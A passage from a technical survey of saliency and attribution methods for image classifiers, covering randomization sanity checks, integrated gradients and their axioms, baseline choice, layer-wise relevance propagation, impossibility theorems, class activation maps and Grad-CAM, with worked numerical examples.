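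Adebayo and colleagues overstated their result when they reported that guided backpropagation maps did not change however many layers they randomized. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, confirmed that a bug in the original code had kept the guided maps identical for early layers. When Sixt and colleagues randomized the last layer using their own code, the maps still did not change, which agrees with Nie and colleagues.

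Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector and found that those from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar. Convolution explains part of the resemblance. A simple example is a network with one filter of 3 by 3 pixels, followed by a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The derivative of the output with respect to a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that link the pixel to positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform region, every position is in the same state, so every pixel has the same derivative. Near an edge, some positions are active and others are not, so the derivative changes. The plain gradient can therefore trace edges even in an untrained network.

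### Why multiplying by the input keeps the image visible

Results were mixed for gradient times input and for integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at points between a baseline and the image, then multiplies that average by the difference between the two. The bird in one of Adebayo and colleagues' photographs remained recognisable in these maps after several blocks of the network had been given random weights. The maps also stayed similar to those from the trained network when compared by SSIM, edge directions and the rank correlation of absolute values, but the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

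Multiplying the gradient by the input explains both findings. Suppose four pixels have values $(0, 0, 0.9, 1)$, two black and two bright. If the trained network's gradient is $(3, -1, 2, -1)$, the product is $(0, 0, 1.8, -1)$. If a random network's gradient is $(-2, 4, -1, 1)$, the product is $(0, 0, -0.9, 1)$. Both products are zero on the black pixels and large in magnitude on the bright ones, so the image is visible in both. The rank correlation between the two products is 0.78 for absolute values and −1 for signed values. Over many pixels with random signs, the signed correlation tends to zero.

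A linear model $f(x) = w^\top x$ makes the point in general. Its gradient is $w$, which is white noise if the weights are random. Integrated gradients with baseline $\bar{x}$ gives

$$(x - \bar{x}) \odot w$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and with random weights this is a noisy version of the image. Adebayo and colleagues print $w/2$ in place of $w$. The factor of one half is a slip, since the gradient equals $w$ along the whole path, but it only dims the map evenly and does not affect their point.

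The surviving image may not be a fault. In a linear model with a black baseline, a black pixel contributes nothing to the score under any weights, so a correct attribution must be zero there for trained and random models alike. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2018 reply in which Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly, who helped develop integrated gradients, show that the method passes the randomization test if the tester keeps the signs of the attributions.

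A map can also change too much. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) presents a variant of gradient times input whose map goes almost blank when only the last layer of a VGG-19 is random. This is an excellent result by the test's standard, but the trained layers below still respond to the bird in the image, and the random last layer still computes a score from their output. A blank map does not explain that score.

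### Rules that lose track of the class

Guided backpropagation is not the only altered rule that ignores later layers. Sixt and colleagues found the same fault in several common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation and traced it to their use of positive contributions alone. Each layer then multiplies the backward signal by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices turns almost any starting signal in the same direction. Suppose that each layer multiplies by

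$$A = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and that the signal starts as $(1, 0)$ for "polar bear" and as $(0, 1)$ for "arctic fox". After four layers the signals are $(0.506, 0.494)$ and $(0.494, 0.506)$, so the two classes get nearly the same map. Randomizing the last layer changes only the starting signal, and the map hardly responds to that either.

Sixt and colleagues checked this by comparing the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen one. The SSIM was very close to 1 for the affected methods and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Among the altered rules they tested, only DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions mix during the backward pass, avoided the problem. Comparing two classes has an advantage over randomization because both scores come from a properly trained network.

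They acknowledge that the fault may be harmless in some applications. For example, Alzheimer's disease affects the whole brain, and brain scans for it contain no conflicting evidence, so highlighting local features may be enough.

### Noise, surviving features and the choice of task

Binder and colleagues began with a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did badly on randomization tests, but they clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients when the researchers blurred the image regions with the highest scores in each map and tracked the fall in the class probability.

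One cause of the conflict is that the similarity measures reward noise. SSIM contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a constant. For two unrelated noise patterns the covariance is about zero, and the factor is small. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh noise for every map would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps are noisy, so part of their success in the test may come from the noise.

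Another cause is that randomizing from the top down leaves the lower layers trained until near the end. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a faithful map must leave the lake dark before and after the upper layers are randomized. Strongly active features also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues prove a bound for a single neuron with random weights. If its input activations form two groups of equal size, one at least ten times as strong as the other, the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the strong group.

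Residual networks preserve even more, because their shortcuts bypass the randomized layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores remained significantly correlated with their original values. A faithful map should therefore change little, and a method could score better on the test only by becoming less faithful, for instance by adding noise. They conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map at all, but should not be used to rank methods that pass.

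Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of task. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a random network may respond to the digit, as a trained network should. In that case, similarity between the two networks' maps cannot be used to judge the method. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem because they often show one centred object.

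They therefore designed tasks that require a trained network to ignore part of the image. In one, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the erasure. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the addition. A third task paired photographs from two groups of five ImageNet classes, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. On all three tasks, the guided backpropagation maps of trained networks looked clearly different from those of random ones. In one pair of photographs, the trained network's map highlighted an espresso and left out the baboon beside it, while a random network's map covered both. Guided backpropagation therefore passes this modified test, as the gradient does.

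Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye, from examples. Their result is compatible with the theory of Nie and colleagues, because networks trained on different tasks can learn different filters, and guided backpropagation is sensitive to filters. Yona and Greenfeld did not compare maps for two classes within one trained network, which is where guided backpropagation does worst.

The outcome of a randomization test can depend on the network as well as the task. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), SmoothGrad combined with guided backpropagation failed on one detector, but not on the others shown, when used to explain the position of the box around a detected object.

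### What a pass or a failure supports

If a method's maps stay the same when the later layers are randomized, the method cannot help anyone find a fault in those layers. A single unchanged map is weaker evidence, because the randomized network's score may depend on the same pixels. For example, if randomization changes the snow detector's score from $8N$ to $-3N$, a faithful map of absolute values highlights the snow both times. To rule this out, a tester needs to compare maps for networks or classes known to rely on different regions. If those maps are still alike, the method does not explain the choice of class.

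Passing a randomization test shows only that the weights affect the map. For example, a method could invert the gradient saliency map so that the least sensitive pixels are the brightest. Inverting the maps from both the original and randomized models leaves their rank correlation unchanged, so by that measure the inverted map passes whenever the original does, even though it highlights the wrong pixels. Learned masks also pass, according to *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), but this does not establish that they cover the right regions.

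### Repaired tests and their use in 2025 and 2026

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test in two ways. Smooth MPRT ("model parameter randomisation test") averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing it, to reduce the effect of noise in the maps. It also randomizes the layers from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods did worse on this test, with much higher similarity scores, while guided backpropagation was barely affected. But the largest gap between methods on VGG-16 shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34, so noise accounts for only a small part of the differences.

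Efficient MPRT does without a similarity measure. It randomizes the whole network and calculates how much more disordered the map becomes:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ and $\hat{e}$ are the maps before and after randomization, and $\xi$ is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values. If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, $q$ is 0.5. The entropy of a map that is noisy from the start can rise only a little, so noise no longer improves a method's score. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad by this measure, reversing the order Adebayo and colleagues found. But maps made of random values, which should rank last, sometimes ranked above SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

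Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests themselves, from 0 to 1, on how consistently each responded to minor and disruptive changes in the images or the network. Across their settings, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, the smooth version between 0.53 and 0.69, and the efficient version between 0.55 and 0.74. The revised versions usually improved on the original, but only modestly. The explanations from all ten methods in the study changed to some degree under randomization, so all ten methods passed by a strict yes-or-no standard.

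Researchers still routinely use the test when they introduce a new method, and some have changed it in response to the criticism. *Playing the network backward* (2026) compares maps at each stage of the cumulative randomization, as Adebayo and colleagues did, but leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomizes ten layers chosen at random and adds a separate test that shuffles the image's pixels. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) also randomizes from the top down, and reports that the object's shape disappears from its maps before the edges do. The edges last because the early layers that detect them are still trained, as Binder and colleagues' argument would predict.

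The result of a randomization test can still depend on the similarity measure. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), randomizing the last three layers of a VGG-16 barely changed one method's maps as measured by rank correlation (about 1.00) and edge directions (about 0.99), but SSIM fell to around 0.5. The measures disagreed more in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which fully randomized a small vision transformer. The cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, but the rank correlation was negative and the brightest tenth of the patches overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps $(10, 11, 9)$ and $(10, 9, 11)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.99 even though they rank their three patches in opposite orders.

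*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports that, in a vision transformer that identifies bird species, reinitialising only the learned prototypes that represent the classes cut accuracy from 92.0% to 1.5% and the rank correlation between the old and new explanations from 1 to 0. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied the randomization test to Aurora, a weather forecasting model, with five random seeds. With fully random weights, the maps from integrated gradients and two other methods became almost uniform. *GeoXplain* treats passing the test as necessary for trusting the maps, but not as proof that they are scientifically valid.

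## Contribution: dividing the class score among the pixels

Compared with a baseline image that lacks its information, a pixel can contribute a lot to the class score even where the score is insensitive to it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has a single input:

$$F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient saliency map would be dark. Yet the output is 1 higher than at a baseline of $x' = 0$, and only $x$ can have raised it. Their method, integrated gradients, multiplies the distance from the baseline by the average gradient along the way:

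$$(2 - 0)\int_0^1 F'(2\alpha)\,d\alpha = 2\left(\int_0^{1/2} 1\,d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^1 0\,d\alpha\right) = 1$$

The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the contribution is 1.

### Input times gradient

When the class score is a linear function of the pixels with no constant term, the product of each pixel's value and its derivative is exactly that pixel's term in the score. These products also add up to the score in a network of convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling without biases (added constants), because doubling the input of such a network doubles its output.

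Biases can break this rule. The three-pixel classifier from the gradient saliency map example has the score $S = \mathrm{ReLU}(2a - b) + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c - 1)$. For the image $(1, 1, 0.8)$, the products are $(2, -1, 0)$, which add up to the score of 1. The second product is negative because $b$ lowers the score. If $c$ is 2 instead, the products are $(2, -1, 1)$, which add up to 2, but the score is 1.5 because the constant inside the second ReLU lowers it by 0.5. In the one-input network above, the product at $x = 2$ is zero and the whole score comes from a constant.

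### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with the score and distribute it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. They call each neuron's share its relevance, $R$, and require every layer to have the same total:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

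The last sum runs over the pixels. In the basic rule, neuron $k$'s relevance goes to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and the connection has weight $w_{ik}$, it receives

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Suppose a network has inputs $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 1$. Its hidden neurons are $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2) = 4$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) = 3$, and its score is $h_1 + h_2 = 7$.

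| | Relevance | Passed to $x_1$ | Passed to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| $h_2$ | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| Total | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The total is 7 at every layer. The message from $h_2$ to $x_2$ is negative because $x_2$ reduces that neuron's activation.

Many different divisions of the score satisfy conservation. Bach and colleagues describe their method as a set of constraints that different algorithms can satisfy, and they give an example of a bad algorithm that conserves the total. For a linear classifier, it divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each term. Every pixel's share then has the same sign as the score, so when the score is positive, no pixel can count as evidence against the class.

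They also propose a rule that handles positive and negative inputs to a neuron separately, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that add up to 1. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, all of the relevance of $h_2$ goes to $x_1$, and the result is $(5, 2)$ instead of $(6, 1)$, which also adds up to 7. Sixt and colleagues found that rules of this kind, which use only positive contributions, lose information about the class.

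Another variant deals with inputs that nearly cancel. If a neuron with a relevance of 1 receives inputs of 5 and −4.9, the basic rule sends back 50 and −49. Adding a stabiliser $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to the denominator halves both messages but loses half of the neuron's relevance. Biases also absorb relevance, unless the user redistributes it among the inputs.

In ReLU networks, the basic rule is equivalent to multiplying the input by the gradient. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows this for networks with piecewise linear activations when the calculation includes the biases, and *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves a similar result for the version with $\varepsilon$. In the example, the score near $(2, 1)$ equals $3x_1 + x_2$, so the products of input and gradient are again 6 and 1. Relevance propagation therefore gives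 substantially different attributions only with other rules, such as the one with $\alpha$ and $\beta$, or with another treatment of biases.

### Integrated gradients and their axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a method that they could justify without an experiment. Every test they considered had the same weakness: a bad result could come from the attribution method, from a misbehaving model or from the unnatural images that the test created. They therefore wrote down properties that any attribution should have, which they called axioms, and looked for a method that satisfied them. For an image $x$ and a baseline $x'$, integrated gradients assign to pixel value $i$

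$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a black baseline, the path is a series of copies of the photograph that brighten evenly from black to normal. A program replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced points along it. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true total. For the one-input network, 5 points give 0.8 and 25 points give 0.96.

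Exact attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness, so anyone can check the error by comparing the computed sum with this difference. Completeness also ensures that integrated gradients satisfy the sensitivity axiom, which requires a feature to get a non-zero attribution if it is the only difference between the image and the baseline and their outputs differ. The plain gradient fails this requirement at $x = 2$ in the first example.

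Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The two differ only in where they subtract the 1, and their outputs always agree. At $(3, 1)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the attributions to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are:

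| | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, no relevance to biases | 1.5, −0.5 | 2, −1 |
| Relevance propagation, biases absorb their share | 3, −1 | 3, −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, −0.5 | 1.5, −0.5 |

Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that relevance propagation violates the axiom. The table shows that this depends on how the biases are treated. If the biases absorb their share of the relevance, relevance propagation equals input times gradient and satisfies the axiom, but the inputs then receive a total of 2 for an output of 1. Integrated gradients satisfy both the axiom and the requirement on the total.

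### Whether the axioms leave only one method

The 2017 paper claimed that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies all its axioms. It argued first that only path methods, which accumulate gradients along some path from the baseline to the image, satisfy four of them: completeness, implementation invariance, linearity, and a rule that an input the output never depends on gets zero. Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their attributions. The paper then argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Later work found errors in both steps.

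In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) traced the first error to a theorem borrowed from economics about sharing the cost of a project. The theorem assumes that extra demand never lowers the cost and that nobody pays a negative share, but a class score can fall when a pixel gets brighter. Without these assumptions, paths that double back also satisfy the four axioms, and they can give absurd results. For example, suppose $F = x_1 x_2$ and a path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ goes once counterclockwise around the whole square, then along its bottom and right sides again. This path assigns −1 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$. The sum is correct, but $x_1$ gets a negative contribution even though raising it never lowers the output. The straight line gives each input 0.5.

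Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the first step by adding an axiom that no attribution may be negative if the output never falls on the way from the baseline to the image. The remaining methods are averages over paths that never double back. Lerma and Lucas had already refuted the second step in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) by constructing other paths that treat interchangeable inputs alike. They considered their counterexample artificial and saw no reason to give up straight lines. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adopted a different path, which adapts to the model to reduce noise, and proved that it has the same symmetry.

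*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a sound proof that integrated gradients are the only method that satisfies certain other sets of axioms. In one result, the straight line is the only path that never doubles back, preserves symmetry and is unaffected by a change of units, provided the model, image and baseline all change together.

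This settles the mathematics, but people can still reasonably reject an axiom. For the imagined photograph of two polar bears, integrated gradients from a grey baseline give the left bear all the credit for the bears' part of the score. The average over all orders of uncovering the regions, which economists call the Shapley value, divides that credit between the two. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, where their method gives all the credit to $x_1$ and the Shapley value divides it equally. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", but object that computing the Shapley value exactly is infeasible for thousands of pixels.

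### The choice of baseline

All of these uniqueness results take the baseline as given. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one with a score near zero, so that the attributions add up to roughly the score itself. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, and suggest a black image. A near-zero score alone isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero, and attributions computed with that photograph as the baseline would partly reflect the alteration.

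Black objects get no credit when the baseline is black, just as they get none from input times gradient when zero stands for black. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird. Suppose a classifier detects a dark ball on a bright background with the score $S = b - a$, where $a$ is the ball's brightness and $b$ is the background's. In the photograph, $a = 0$ and $b = 1$.

| Baseline | Score of the baseline | Contribution of the ball | Contribution of the background |
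|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mid-grey | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every row satisfies completeness, and every baseline is a blank image with a score of zero, so the advice from 2017 gives no reason to prefer one over another. A grey baseline would give zero attribution to an object of the same grey, although it looks like a fair compromise here.

The baseline also affects what an attribution's sign means. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method, with a black baseline, to a network that grades eye damage from diabetes. Retinal lesions received positive attributions at their edges and negative ones inside. The researchers took this to show that the network focuses on the boundary. But a negative value means that raising the pixel from black to its actual brightness lowered the output along the path. A dark interior might therefore count as evidence of disease,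 even though the map marks the interior as evidence against disease.

Even the meaning of zero depends on how the input is encoded. Suppose one network computes $2x$ and receives the input 3. A second network receives every input with 10 added, so it receives 13, and computes $2x' - 20$. Both networks output 6, and their outputs match for every other original input too. Yet input times gradient gives 6 for the first and 26 for the second, and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give the same two values.

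Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested such shifts on handwritten digits. One network took pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, with the first-layer biases adjusted so that the outputs matched. Plain gradient maps were identical for the two networks, but maps from input times gradient, relevance propagation and integrated gradients with a zero baseline differed between them. Integrated gradients gave matching maps when the baseline was the darkest value in the data, since that value shifts along with the images. But when the researchers added a checkerboard pattern to every image and again compensated in the biases, the checkerboard appeared in the integrated gradients maps for every baseline they tried.

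These failures are easy to fix once someone knows about the shift. In the numerical example, the second network encodes zero as 10, so a baseline of 10 gives $2 \times (13 - 10) = 6$. Adding the checkerboard to the baseline has the same effect. The experiment is therefore a stronger objection to input times gradient, which has no baseline to adjust, than to integrated gradients. It still shows that a baseline has to be an image chosen for a reason, and a program's default value may not have been chosen that way.

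The choice of baseline makes a measurable difference on ordinary photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) scored maps for 500 ImageNet photographs on a ResNet-18 by how much restoring or removing the top-ranked pixels affects the classifier's output. Integrated gradients scored 0.156 with a zero baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. The paper's own method, which restores coarse structure before fine detail, stayed between 0.314 and 0.345.

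### Replacing the single baseline

One response is to accept that every contribution is a comparison with a baseline, and to choose that baseline deliberately. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues that any image can serve as the baseline, even one whose score is not near zero, because the attributions explain only the difference between the baseline and the input image. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which concerns microscope slides of tissue, the baseline for a slide with a tumour comes from slides without one. The map then shows what separates this slide from healthy tissue, which a pathologist might want to know. The thousand ImageNet classes offer no such obvious choice of baseline.

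Another option is to average the results from many baselines, as *expected gradients* does with many training images. *FRInGe* (2026) groups it with methods that construct sets of baselines or weight candidate baselines differently. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that each baseline carries its own assumption about what a missing feature is. Averaging combines several of these assumptions, and the user still has to choose which ones.

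The images along the path also cause problems. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that a path from a black image starts with images unlike any in the training data, where training does not constrain the gradients. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, show the effect using functions of two inputs. They moved a bump in the function around a circle, far from the point they were explaining. The integrated gradients at that point changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the straight line from the baseline.

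Their method, Reveal-IG, replaces the path through images with a path through probability distributions. Each colour value of each pixel starts as a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the training data. The distribution gradually moves and narrows until it is centred on the actual value, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in normalised units. The method divides the change in the average score over images drawn from these distributions:

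$$a_i = \int_0^1 \dot\mu_i\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial \mu_i}\,dt + \int_0^1 \dot\ell_i\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial \ell_i}\,dt, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[f(z)]$$

Here $z$ is a random image, $\mu_i$ is the mean for pixel value $i$ and $\ell_i$ is the logarithm of its variance. Dots mark derivatives with respect to $t$, which runs from 0 to 1 along the path. The second term is the contribution from becoming certain about a pixel's value. A pixel equal to the starting mean can therefore still receive a contribution, which it never does with an ordinary baseline of the same colour. In a linear model, however, the average score doesn't depend on the variance, so the second term is zero and such a pixel again receives no contribution.

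Murphy and Shrestha compared eight methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they restored or removed pixels in order, starting with the highest positive attributions. Reveal-IG scored 0.234 on a ResNet-50, compared with 0.104 for the next best method and 0.076 for integrated gradients. On a vision transformer, the scores were 0.495, 0.269 and 0.209. The improvement comes mostly from the signs of Reveal-IG's attributions, since its advantage nearly disappeared when they ranked pixels by absolute value. With that ranking, another method was marginally ahead on the ResNet-50.

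Another test measured how well the attributions of a random set of pixels predict the change in score when those pixels are removed. All the maps predicted it poorly. Reveal-IG had the highest correlation on both networks, at about 0.08, compared with 0.02 for integrated gradients.

Reveal-IG takes about 1.1 seconds per photograph on the ResNet-50, roughly seven times as long as integrated gradients. It draws each pixel independently, so its random images look like noise. Because the final distribution still has some spread, the attributions add up to a change in the average score, which is not exactly the photograph's score. Murphy and Shrestha acknowledge that their method requires choosing a family of distributions instead of a baseline.

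### What an attribution cannot tell

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two common inferences are unreliable for a large family of methods: that a positive attribution means more of the feature would raise the score, and that a zero attribution means the model ignores the feature. The family includes integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on the Shapley value.

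Their theorem has three main premises, the first of which is completeness. When there is only one feature, completeness alone fixes its attribution, whatever the model does nearby. These three models all go from 0 at the baseline $x' = 0$ to 1 at $x = 2$:

| Model | Just around $x = 2$ | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| $x/2$ | rises | 1 |
| $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | flat | 1 |
| $2x - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$ | falls | 1 |

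Linearity extends the argument to images when the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each pixel. It requires each pixel to get the attribution that its own function would get alone, and completeness then determines that attribution as it does in the table.

The last premise is that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any chosen way near the image and follow a simple piecewise linear function further away. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this. Adjusting the function far from the image can then give the attribution any desired value, whatever the model does near the image.

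Suppose a user sees only a pixel's attribution and must decide whether small increases in that pixel's value raise or lower the score. By the theorem, the worst-case probability of recognising a model whose score rises and the worst-case probability of recognising one whose score falls add up to at most 1, which is what tossing a coin achieves. The same limit applies to deciding whether the score responds to the pixel at all, which is what matters when checking for a spurious cue.

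This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for trained networks than for the models in the proof. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of three sets of small images and changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the effects about as well as random guessing. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around the image, did no better on images but sometimes did much better on tables of data. The experiment sampled only ten pixels per image and treated each as a separate feature, so it is weaker evidence about whole regions, such as the snow behind a bear.

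Despite the theorem, attributions by definition still divide the difference in class score between the image and the baseline. If the model is linear, they also show how it behaves. The gradient correctly describes the effect of sufficiently small changes, because it does not depend on a distant baseline.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate $L$, testing $n$ random changes of size up to $\delta$ detects an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ with a probability of

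$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs of the model have a 92% chance of detecting an effect of one pixel. For ten pixels that may vary independently, such as those of a watermark, a 90% chance requires an estimated 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so direct testing is practical only when the user can name a few regions or a specific alteration.

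### Correlated pixels

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can reflect each individual model, stay the same after retraining, and order every pair of features. Two networks trained from different random starting points may be equally accurate but rely on different members of a correlated pair.

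Their theorem is about a feature's overall importance to a model, and most of their data are tables, in which a column such as income means the same thing in every row. A pixel position has no fixed meaning across photographs, but neighbouring pixels within a photograph are strongly correlated, so the same reasoning suggests that their exact ranking in a heat map could change with the training run. Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging attributions over many trained models and accepting ties between interchangeable features. For images, that would mean comparing regions instead of single pixels. But the average would describe the training procedure, so someone who wants to know why a particular network made a mistake would still need that network's own map.

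## Evidence by location: class activation maps, Grad-CAM and transformers

One way to compare regions is to divide the class score among the cells of the last feature maps instead of among the pixels. A cell's contribution is much easier to calculate because the cell is only a step or two away from the score, while a pixel affects the score through every layer of the network. The last feature maps also respond to whole parts of objects and keep the layout of the image, which fully connected layers discard.

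The result is coarse. For ResNet-50, for example, it is a grid of 7 by 7 cells that must be interpolated to the size of the photograph. This assumes that each cell reflects the pixels beneath it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls this assumption "a huge leap of trust", but accepts it as roughly right because convolutional networks preserve location from layer to layer.

### Dividing the score by location

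Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that end in global average pooling. Such a network averages each of its last feature maps over all locations, then computes each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of feature map $k$ at location $(i, j)$, $Z$ the number of locations, $w^c_k$ the weight of feature map $k$ for class $c$, and $b_c$ a bias. Exchanging the order of the two sums gives

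$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w^c_k\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = b_c + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M_c(i,j), \qquad M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}$$

$M_c$ is the class activation map. Dividing its value at a location by $Z$ gives that location's exact contribution to the score. These contributions add up to the whole score except for the bias, which Zhou and colleagues set to zero because it had almost no effect on classification.

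For example, a network might have two feature maps, one for white fur and one for bare rock, each a grid of 2 by 2 cells. The weights for "polar bear" are 3 and −1, and the bias is 0.5.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Rock | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Class activation map | 12 | 5 | −3 | 6 | 5 |
| Contribution to the score | 3 | 1.25 | −0.75 | 1.5 | |

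The score is $3 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 + 0.5 = 5.5$. The four contributions add up to 5, and the bias adds the remaining 0.5.

The division is exact for the score but not for the probability, so it has the same problem that Srinivas and Fleuret raised about shifts common to all classes. Adding 2 to the weight of the rock map for every class leaves all the probabilities unchanged. But it raises the weight for "polar bear" from −1 to 1, which changes the bottom left cell of the class activation map from −3, evidence against the bear, to 3, evidence for it.

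Most networks of the time had fully connected layers at the end, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers and retrain. This usually raised the classification error by one or two percentage points. They also removed some late layers to get a finer grid, with 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. This cut the localisation error of the convolutional network GoogLeNet from 49.3% to 43.0%, even though the modified network classified slightly worse.

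### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to retrain. Their method takes the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of a feature map and uses the average as that map's weight:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k\right)$$

Grad-CAM works with any convolutional network that has a differentiable output, including captioning models. In a network with global average pooling, the derivative of the class score with respect to feature map $k$ is $w^c_k / Z$ at every cell, so Grad-CAM reproduces the class activation map apart from the constant factor and the ReLU.

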